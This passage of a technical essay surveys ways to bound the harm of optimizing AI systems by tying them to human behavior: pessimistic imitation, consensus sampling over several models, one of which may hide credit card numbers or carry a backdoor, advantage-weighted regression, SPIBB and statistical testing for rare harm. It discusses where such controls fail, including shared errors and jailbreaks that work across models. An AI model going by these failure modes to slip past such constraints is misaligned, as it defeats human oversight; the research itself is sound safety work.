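In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator meant to give no action more probability than the demonstrator does. It ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

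Suppose the trading desk faces an event that no record covers, and three hypotheses about the employees fit the record so far. The first is true, and the third is a switching copy with a weight of 0.1 percent.

| Plan | First hypothesis (weight 60%) | Second (39.9%) | Third (0.1%) | Bayesian average | Minimum of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 60% | 40% | 0% | 52% | 40% |
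| Individual shares | 30% | 50% | 0% | 38% | 30% |
| Short-term swings | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Giant orders | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Ask an employee | | | | | 20% |

A 0.01-quantilizer built on the Bayesian average places the giant orders 10 percent of the time, although the employees never would. With α = 0.01, the pessimistic imitator drops the third hypothesis and gives the orders a probability of zero, so a quantilizer built on it never places them, whatever the value of q.

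The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among those the imitator keeps. If the data really come from that hypothesis, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with α below δ times its prior weight, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Its minimum is then never above the true probability:

β̂(a) ≤ β(a) for every action.

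Theorem 4 in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses this inequality to show that a limit on the optimizer's KL divergence from the imitator also limits its KL divergence from the demonstrators, because lowering the base probabilities can only raise a KL divergence. The optimizer therefore can't do anything the demonstrators never do. This holds even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

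The quantilizer's bound returns as well. Each action the system takes by itself has a probability of at most β(a)/q, and when it asks for help, the expected harm is that of the demonstrators. Adding the small chance that the imitator has dropped the truth gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q + 1) · E_β[c] + δC,

where C is the largest possible cost. In the running example of a one-in-a-million disaster with q = 0.01, this is about 10⁻⁴ plus δ, and no error in the clone appears in it. A KL budget gains less, because it limits rare events only weakly even when it refers to the right distribution.

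*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same idea to harm. It uses a set of plausible theories of the world that very probably includes the true one, in which case the true chance of harm is no higher than the largest estimate in the set. A system can use this bound to block individual actions, but someone has to define harm in advance, which a density constraint does not require.

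### What asking for help costs

A small α protects the true hypothesis, but it also keeps far-fetched ones. In the trading example, setting α to 0.0001 would bring in the third hypothesis, so all four minimums would be zero and the system would only ask for help. With realistic numbers, such as a 1,000-bit program describing the demonstrators and a δ of 10⁻⁴, α must be below about 10⁻³⁰⁵. The imitator then also keeps the switching copies of its leading hypotheses for Δ up to about 1,000 bits. It will tend to ask for help at the same simple, unprecedented events where an ordinary Bayesian imitator fails to constrain the optimizer. Once the demonstrator has acted normally there, the copies that predicted something else lose their weight.

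Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the truth. A finite sum of cubes still permits an unlimited number of requests. For example, θ could fall as t^−0.4, which means about 6,600 requests in the first million steps and more forever after.

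In their toy example, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four yes-or-no features each time with probabilities that suit the client. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator 487 times on average, or for about 4 percent of the recommendations. Clients in the simulation leave if their recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes, but none did. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The same constant appears in another theorem, which limits the probability of events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. In the toy example, that limit is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

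A simpler calculation is more useful over short periods. At each step, the imitator takes an action by itself with probability at most β(a), and the demonstrator may also take it when asked, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ)β(a). Over 100 steps with θ = 0.001, no sequence of actions becomes more than about 1.1 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

An optimizer that is not allowed to ask soon exhausts its budget. If one percent of the probability is missing at each step, every policy that always acts diverges from the pessimistic imitator by at least 0.01 nats per step, or 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Language models choose hundreds of tokens per answer, so the divergence adds up quickly. At one percent per token, the imitator would have only an 8 percent chance of finishing a 256-token answer without asking.

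Some dependence on people seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and whose mistakes may be irreparable. It shows that in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard online learner could learn, the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero. The paper also assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) extends this work and shows that an agent can learn both safely and effectively by asking for help and transferring knowledge between similar states.

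The approach also limits what the system can achieve. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another doubted that imitation is the more limited approach, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Someone disagreed in a reply, arguing that we would happily reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are not things we might do. The paper accepts part of this objection and claims only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

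### Replacing the list of programs with a few models

Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator on a realistic problem, because it has to weigh an enormous list of hypotheses at every step. Training a neural network produces a single model and does not rank all the models that fit the data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* names the lack of a tractable approximation as its biggest limitation. Without one, the paper's repair could not be tested.

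One could train several networks and take the minimum of their probability estimates. This works if, for each harmful action, at least one network gives it no more probability than people do, even if none of the networks is correct overall. If each of five networks independently had a one in ten chance of overstating a particular action's probability, the chance that all five did so would be one in 100,000. But networks with the same design and data tend to make the same mistakes, and ensembles of imitators can be falsely confident away from their training data, just as single networks are. The paper expresses reluctance to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that they cover every relevant kind of hypothesis.

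The closest practical method comes from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which deals with models that may be malicious. It starts with k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the probability that each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

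In each round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability assigned by the s safe models, so over R rounds the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the minimum over all models, as the pessimistic imitator does, but it needs only samples and probabilities from a few networks. An optimizer whose density ratio relative to this sampler is capped at 1/q would have a risk of at most R/q times the average risk of the safest s models.

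Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image generator. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It abstained for 37 percent of prompts at R = 1 and for none at R = 4. They acknowledge that this was an easy case. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they had identical distributions, and the third put all of its probability on its own image.

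The overlap between separately developed language models, meaning the total probability they share, can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less. When it has rejected every candidate, it flips a coin to decide whether to return one of them anyway. The variant can therefore return an output to which every safe model gives zero probability, which the original algorithm never does.

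Shared errors are a problem for both versions. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many language models at once. The teacher's silence may be similar. Most language models would probably continue a long run of empty lines, so taking the minimum over several of them would somewhat increase the penalty for switching to silence but leave almost no penalty on the rest of the conversation.

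## Guarantees that do not rest on an exact behavior model

Engineers who can't run the pessimistic imitator have less demanding options. They can sample actions from people, reweight recorded actions instead of modeling how likely each one was, use a theorem that allows for estimation error, or test the system for harm.

### Choosing among people's own proposals

Suppose k people each propose an action, and the system carries out the proposal with the highest measured reward. The best-of-k bound from the first section then limits the expected cost to k·E_β[c]. Modeling error does not affect this bound because there is no behavior model. The bound holds even if the people copy one another, because the chance that at least one of them proposes a given action is at most the sum of their individual chances.

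The bound holds only if people propose what they would otherwise do. If employees know that their desk will adopt the most profitable of 100 plans, they may write bolder plans than they would carry out themselves. Their past trading would then be poor evidence of how harmful their proposals are.

With k = 100, a decision that takes one person ten minutes requires nearly 17 hours of work. If measured rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 100 proposals scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten and 1.0 for the best of four. Going from ten proposals to 100 therefore raises the best score by about one standard deviation, but multiplies both the work and the limit on harm by ten.

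Tasks with many steps are harder because the multiples compound. Asking 100 people at each of ten steps takes 1,000 proposals and gives a total multiple of 10²⁰. A total multiple of 100 would allow a choice between two proposals at six of the steps and no choice at the others. The alternative is to collect 100 complete courses of action and choose once. This works for a report or a computer program, which does no harm until someone uses it. But people can't trade for a month in 100 different ways and keep only the best month, because the harm from all 100 would happen before the selection.

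When many people have faced the same situation, a quantilizer can use their recorded actions as its proposals. If it ranks n recorded actions and samples from the top fraction q, it takes action a with probability at most 1/q times that action's share of the record. This share varies between records, but its average over possible records is exactly β(a), so the expected cost, averaged over records, is at most E_β[c]/q.

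Suppose people cause the disaster once in a million actions, the record contains 1,000 actions, and q = 0.01. In 99.9 percent of cases the record contains no disaster, and the quantilizer never causes one. In the remaining 0.1 percent, the disaster may be among the ten best-scoring actions, in which case the quantilizer causes it one time in ten. The overall probability is therefore at most 10⁻⁴, as the bound requires. But a system that reuses such a record for every decision will cause the disaster repeatedly. In most tasks, a situation also rarely recurs exactly, so the record has only one proposal for it.

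### Reweighting the record

Several offline learning methods use the recorded actions without estimating their density. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better an action seems to be than the average action in the same situation. They look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a limit on its average KL divergence from the behavior policy. The solution is

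π*(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)/Z(s),

where λ sets how strongly the policy favors better actions, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one.

To turn this target into a policy that can run, they fit a network π_θ by minimizing KL(π*‖π_θ). That means maximizing the average of ln π_θ(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. An average over π* is the same as an average over β in which each action counts in proportion to exp(A/λ), and the record already consists of draws from β. The training objective is therefore a weighted form of behavioral cloning:

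maximize the sum of w(s, a) · ln π_θ(a|s) over the record, with w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/λ).

The density of β does not appear in the loss. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC* that this depends on the direction of the divergence, because minimizing KL(π_θ‖π*) would require β's density at actions the network proposes, and so a behavior model.

Large weights can make the gradients explode, so Peng and colleagues clip them at a maximum W. Clipping also gives the target a cost bound. The target becomes π*(a) = β(a)w(a)/E_β[w], and since no weight exceeds W,

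π*(a) ≤ (W/E_β[w]) · β(a), and E_π*[c] ≤ W · E_β[c]/E_β[w].

On the trading desk, suppose the four plans, from lowest profit to highest, have weights of 0.5, 1, 3 and 20. The average weight under β is 1.07, so the target places the giant orders 18.7 percent of the time, for an expected cost of 18.7. W is 20, so the bound is 20/1.07, which is also 18.7. A quantilizer is the special case in which the top fraction q has weight 1 and everything else has weight 0.

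The derivation holds for any weights between 0 and W, so a wrong estimate of an action's value can reduce the reward but can't break the bound. Without a cap on the weights, there is little protection. In Nair and colleagues' robot-hand tasks, each step without success subtracts one point from the reward, and λ is 0.3. An action that brings success ten steps sooner has an advantage of about 10 and an unclipped weight of about 3 × 10¹⁴. The target then takes that action nearly every time, however rarely people took it.

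The multiple depends on both the cap on the weights and E_β[w] in each situation. If 99 percent of people's actions have a weight of 0.01 and the rest have a weight of 1, the average is about 0.02 and the multiple is about 50, although no weight exceeds 1. Estimating this average requires several actions from the same situation. Nair and colleagues estimated a similar quantity, Z(s), from ten sampled actions and divided the weights by it. Final success fell from 98 to 84 percent on a pen-turning task, from 95 percent to zero on opening a door, and from 54 percent to zero on moving an object. They then left Z(s) out, which changes how much each situation counts in training but not the target within a situation.

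Setting a minimum weight would avoid the need for the estimate. If every weight lies between 1 and W, the average weight is at least 1 in every situation, so the multiple is at most W. However, the target then can't reduce a bad action's probability below 1/W of its human frequency.

### Learning values from recorded actions only

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removes another use of the behavior model. BEAR needed the model to keep actions outside the dataset out of its value updates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates only recorded actions during training and replaces the maximum over actions with an upper expectile.

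The τ-expectile of a set of values is a kind of average. It is the number m that minimizes the average squared error when values below m have weight 1 − τ and values above m have weight τ. Suppose 90 percent of the actions in a situation are worth 0 and 10 percent are worth 10. The expectile is 1 at τ = 0.5, where it equals the ordinary mean, 5 at τ = 0.9, and about 9.2 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best action that people ever take in that situation.

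IQL fits this expectile as the value V(s) of each state, then trains Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′). It uses a separate network for V because otherwise an action that once led to a good state by chance would look like a good action. Neither step uses the policy, which IQL extracts afterward by advantage-weighted regression.

This protects the value estimates, which matter for reward but don't affect the cost bound. The bound depends on the weights and on how well the final network matches the target. IQL's weights also make the multiple harder to judge, because IQL measures advantages against an upper expectile rather than the average. Most advantages are then negative, and E_β[w] can be well below 1.

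### What the final fit adds

Reweighting avoids a model of β, but the system that runs is still a network fitted to samples. If ε is the total variation distance between the network π_θ and the target, and no action costs more than C, then

E_πθ[c] ≤ W · E_β[c]/E_β[w] + εC.

Selection comes before fitting here, so the error is not multiplied by 1/q, as it is when a quantilizer selects from a clone that has already been fitted. The next table uses the one-in-a-million disaster, a multiple of 100 for both methods, and the same two-outcome inequality as before. Excess log loss refers to the clone in the middle column and to the final network, measured against the target, in the last column.

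| Excess log loss (nats) | Worst case, 0.01-quantilizer on a clone | Worst case, reweighting and then fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.00031 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.0105 |

The rows assume equal losses, but weighting the record reduces its effective number of examples to about n · E[w]²/E[w²], which can be as low as n divided by the multiple W/E[w]. With a multiple of 100, a million recorded actions may count as only 10,000. For a well-chosen model family, the excess log loss from limited data shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the final network's excess loss could be 100 times the plain clone's, which would cancel the advantage.

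The advantage remains for errors that more data would not fix. Suppose the drivers pass a tree on either side and the measured reward favors driving straight. A 0.1-quantilizer built on a single-peaked Gaussian clone hits the tree every time. Fitting a Gaussian to only the tenth of recorded drives closest to straight reduces this to 19 percent of the time, but the target that this Gaussian approximates almost never hits the tree. The guarantee therefore still fails, and only a more expressive model of the target would help.

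### Records that include the agent's own actions

Nair and colleagues designed advantage weighted actor critic (AWAC) for robots that learn first from recorded data and then by acting. They argue that methods with an explicit behavior model do badly in the second phase because the model must be updated to fit new data from a changing mixture of policies.

Their evidence comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 runs of a cloned policy. BEAR started well but improved very slowly once the robot began collecting new data. A version with a looser constraint lost performance at first. Nair and colleagues plot the log-likelihood of the data under the fitted behavior models, and it fell as new data arrived. They don't quantify the decline, and they offer it only as a potential explanation for the slow learning.

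The likelihood can fall even if the fit hasn't worsened, because adding the actions of several successive policies makes the behavior more varied, and even a perfect model would assign more varied behavior a lower likelihood. The successive policies in this experiment are networks whose action probabilities one can read, so a test using those probabilities could distinguish a worse fit from more varied behavior.

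On the robot-hand tasks, AWAC earned clearly more reward than a similar method that fits a behavior model. The difference in reward was smaller on simpler walking robots, where BRAC matched AWAC on HalfCheetah and the similar method matched it on Ant.

The added data cause a different problem for a cost bound. AWAC constrains the agent relative to all the data so far, including the agent's own actions. Suppose each round of training can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is in the record, and after the first round 90 percent of the record comes from the agent. An action can then be 9.1 times as common in the record as it is among people, and the next round can raise that to 91. To keep the limit at ten times the human rate, the weighted fit would have to use only the human part of the record. Even the starting records for the hand tasks were only partly human, since Nair and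 colleagues combined 25 human demonstrations with 500 runs of a clone.

### Reweighting compared with selection

Since 2025, researchers have compared weighted cloning with best-of-N selection from a clone, usually with flow models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) favors weighted cloning because it trains the policy only on recorded actions and changes only their frequency. Park and colleagues call it one of the least effective ways to extract a policy, which they attribute to the small number of effective samples and the limited expressiveness of the resulting policy. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that selecting among samples beat methods that adjust a policy along the gradient of the estimated value, especially on puzzle tasks.

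Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a flow model by plain cloning, froze it, and used separately learned values to pick the best of N samples. They tested this method on 30 simulated tasks, from steering a walking robot through a maze to operating a grid of buttons. With values learned by IQL, average success was 68.5 percent for selection, compared with 47.9 percent for a policy trained together with the values.

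They also measured how far three training methods moved a policy from a clone, by counting the actions that fell outside a region meant to contain 95 percent of the clone's actions. The share was 6.8 percent for cloning, 16.8 percent for a policy trained to maximize estimated value with a cloning penalty, and 31.3 percent for advantage-weighted regression, which trains only on recorded actions. Lin and colleagues attribute the last figure to policy and value errors that reinforce each other. That figure alone doesn't show that the network left the range of human behavior, because a faithful target with a density ratio of five could also put 31 percent of its probability outside the region. The measure also misses the clone's own errors, because it uses the clone as a stand-in for the demonstrators.

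*Value Flows* (2025) describes best-of-N selection as an implicit KL constraint toward the clone. The divergence from the clone is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for N = 100. If humans supplied the proposals, the same limit would apply to the divergence from β.

In a task where a robot arm moves two cubes, Lin and colleagues varied N:

| Candidates per decision | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
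| Success (%) | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |

Choosing between two candidates raised success thirteenfold. No single action became more than twice as likely, but the effect built up over many decisions. A harmful course of action that scores well could become more common in the same way. Lin and colleagues think success falls at large N because larger samples include more strange actions with overestimated values. Ordinary ranking errors could also explain the decline, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Having humans propose the candidates would remove the clone's strange actions but not the ranking errors.

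### A theorem with a term for the estimate

Another approach keeps the fitted behavior model and adds its error to the guarantee. It builds on SPIBB, a method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold m, it copies the action's probability from the behavior policy, called the baseline. Elsewhere it is free to optimize. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's.

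The method needs the baseline's probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with recorded frequencies: the number of times people took an action in a situation, divided by the number of visits to that situation. In a situation with no visits, every action gets the same probability. They prove that the allowed shortfall grows from ζ to

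ζ + (2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here R is the largest reward in one step, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, and N the number of recorded trajectories.

The proof splits the comparison between the new policy and the true baseline into two parts. SPIBB's own guarantee covers the new policy's return relative to the estimated baseline. The added term covers the estimated baseline's return relative to the true one by limiting how differently the two baselines visit situations and take actions. Simão and colleagues support one step more by argument than by calculation, reasoning that estimating the baseline from the same record the proof compares it with can only bring the two closer together.

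The added term halves when the number of trajectories quadruples. Adding steps to the same few trajectories doesn't reduce it, because later steps depend on earlier ones. No setting of the method removes the term. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues note, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy.

The experiments included randomly generated problems with 50 situations and four actions. With δ′ = 0.05 and 2,000 trajectories, the largest record used, the added term is 78 percent of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 1 percent would take about 12 million trajectories. The method did much better in practice than this term suggests. Across 250,000 runs per setting, SPIBB had a slightly higher average return with the estimated baseline than with the true one. With the estimated baseline, its worst 1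 percent of results were poor for small records but close to those with the true baseline at around 100 trajectories.

A second test used a simulated helicopter with nine possible actions. Its positions and speeds are continuous, which makes exact counts impossible, so Simão and colleagues estimated the baseline with a neural network or with counts of similar situations. They also tested Soft-SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019). Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with a limit on the total change from the baseline, and changes to actions with little data count more toward that limit. The table gives the share of 1,000 trained policies that beat the baseline's average return, with the trained policies' average return in parentheses.

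| Policy | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural clone alone | 0.2% (1.47) | 3.2% (1.88) |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% (2.85) | 99.2% (3.34) |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 58.2% (2.29) | 97.3% (2.97) |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% (2.99) | 100% (3.54) |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 76.0% (2.48) | 99.6% (3.30) |
| Unconstrained deep Q-learning | 0.1% (−0.77) | 7.6% (0.25) |

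The baseline averaged 2.27, and the clone was clearly worse. Both methods still usually improved on the baseline when they used the clone, at least with 10,000 steps. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB had over a third fewer successes when the estimate was poor.

"Safe" in this work means a measured return no worse than the baseline's, so a hidden cost needs separate treatment. The part of the proof that compares the two baselines applies to any quantity that is bounded at each step, so it also limits how far the clone's total cost can exceed people's. For a single decision among four plans, with a million records and δ′ = 0.05, that limit is about 0.007. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the clone would raise the limit to 0.69, which is nearly useless against a one-in-a-million disaster.

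For this simple case, plain counting gives a much better guarantee. Averaged over possible records, the clone's expected cost equals people's expected cost, E_β[c]. Because the clone's expected cost can't be negative, it is at most 20 times E_β[c] in at least 95 percent of records; otherwise the average would exceed E_β[c]. The quantilizer's bound is then 2,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.002.

SPIBB's rule gives a cost bound by similar reasoning. Suppose a situation has n recorded actions, with n at least m. An action with fewer than m records keeps its recorded frequency. An action with m or more records has a frequency of at least m/n, so even a policy that always takes it exceeds that frequency by a factor of at most n/m. Averaged over records, the expected cost in that situation is therefore at most (n/m) · E_β[c]. Simão and colleagues used m = 7 in the random problems. With n = 1,000, the bound is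 about 143 times E_β[c], and a harmful action that people took seven times could become the only action the policy takes. The bound also loosens as n grows, unless m grows with it.

These guarantees are hard to extend to large sets of actions. With a known baseline, SPIBB's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, but the term added by estimating the baseline grows with the square root of that number. For a system that chooses among 50,000 word fragments in only 1,000 distinct contexts, reducing the added term to 1 percent of the highest return would take about three trillion trajectories. If a whole answer counts as one action, nearly every recorded action occurs once, and the counts give no information about unrecorded actions. Simão and colleagues left continuous actions to future work. A neural clone can generalize between similar actions, as it did between similar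 helicopter positions, but the theorem covers only recorded frequencies in a finite problem.

### Testing for rare harm

Someone could also try to measure harm directly. Suppose each demonstration has a probability p of containing a harmful event, and n independent demonstrations contain none. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that the record leaves plausible:

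p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

Certifying a harmful-event rate of at most 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 demonstrations with no harmful events. If one occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and certification takes about 47,000 demonstrations. Each robot-hand dataset has 25 human demonstrations, so the limit would be 11 percent per demonstration even if all of them were harmless. Many recorded steps from a few people don't count as many independent demonstrations, because each person repeats the same habits.

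This calculation concerns β, and therefore the premise that people rarely do serious harm. A quantilizer multiplies the limit by 1/q. To show that a 0.01-quantilizer built on people's true distribution causes harm at most once in 10,000 decisions, one must show that people cause harm at most once in a million, which takes three million clean demonstrations. Few records are that large, but experience outside the record may help. For example, a firm may know that none of its employees has caused a market crash in decades, even if it has not recorded every trade in a form a model can learn from.

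The same formula works for the clone. If reviewers examine m samples from β̂ and find no harm, the clone's rate of harm is at most 3/m, and a quantilizer built on it has a rate of at most 3/(mq). These bounds are absolute and don't require any comparison with people. When q = 0.01, bounding the quantilizer's rate at 10⁻⁴ takes three million clean reviews. That many samples are easy to generate but hard to review. Testing the quantilizer's own choices takes fewer reviews, because reviewers examine only the clone's samples that fall in the top fraction q by measured reward. The same bound then takes 30,000 clean reviews, although generating the samples still takes three million draws. The result applies only to situations like those in the test, and the test must be repeated if the measured reward or q changes.

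Reviewers must also be able to recognize harm. The density constraint was attractive because its bound holds even for costs that nobody can describe. Such costs show up after people act, since a bad trade loses money or disrupts a market whether or not anyone foresaw it. A clone's sample has no consequences until someone carries it out, so a reviewer has to predict them. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful samples, the limit doubles to 6/m. If they never recognize a certain kind of harm, no number of clean reviews can bound its probability.
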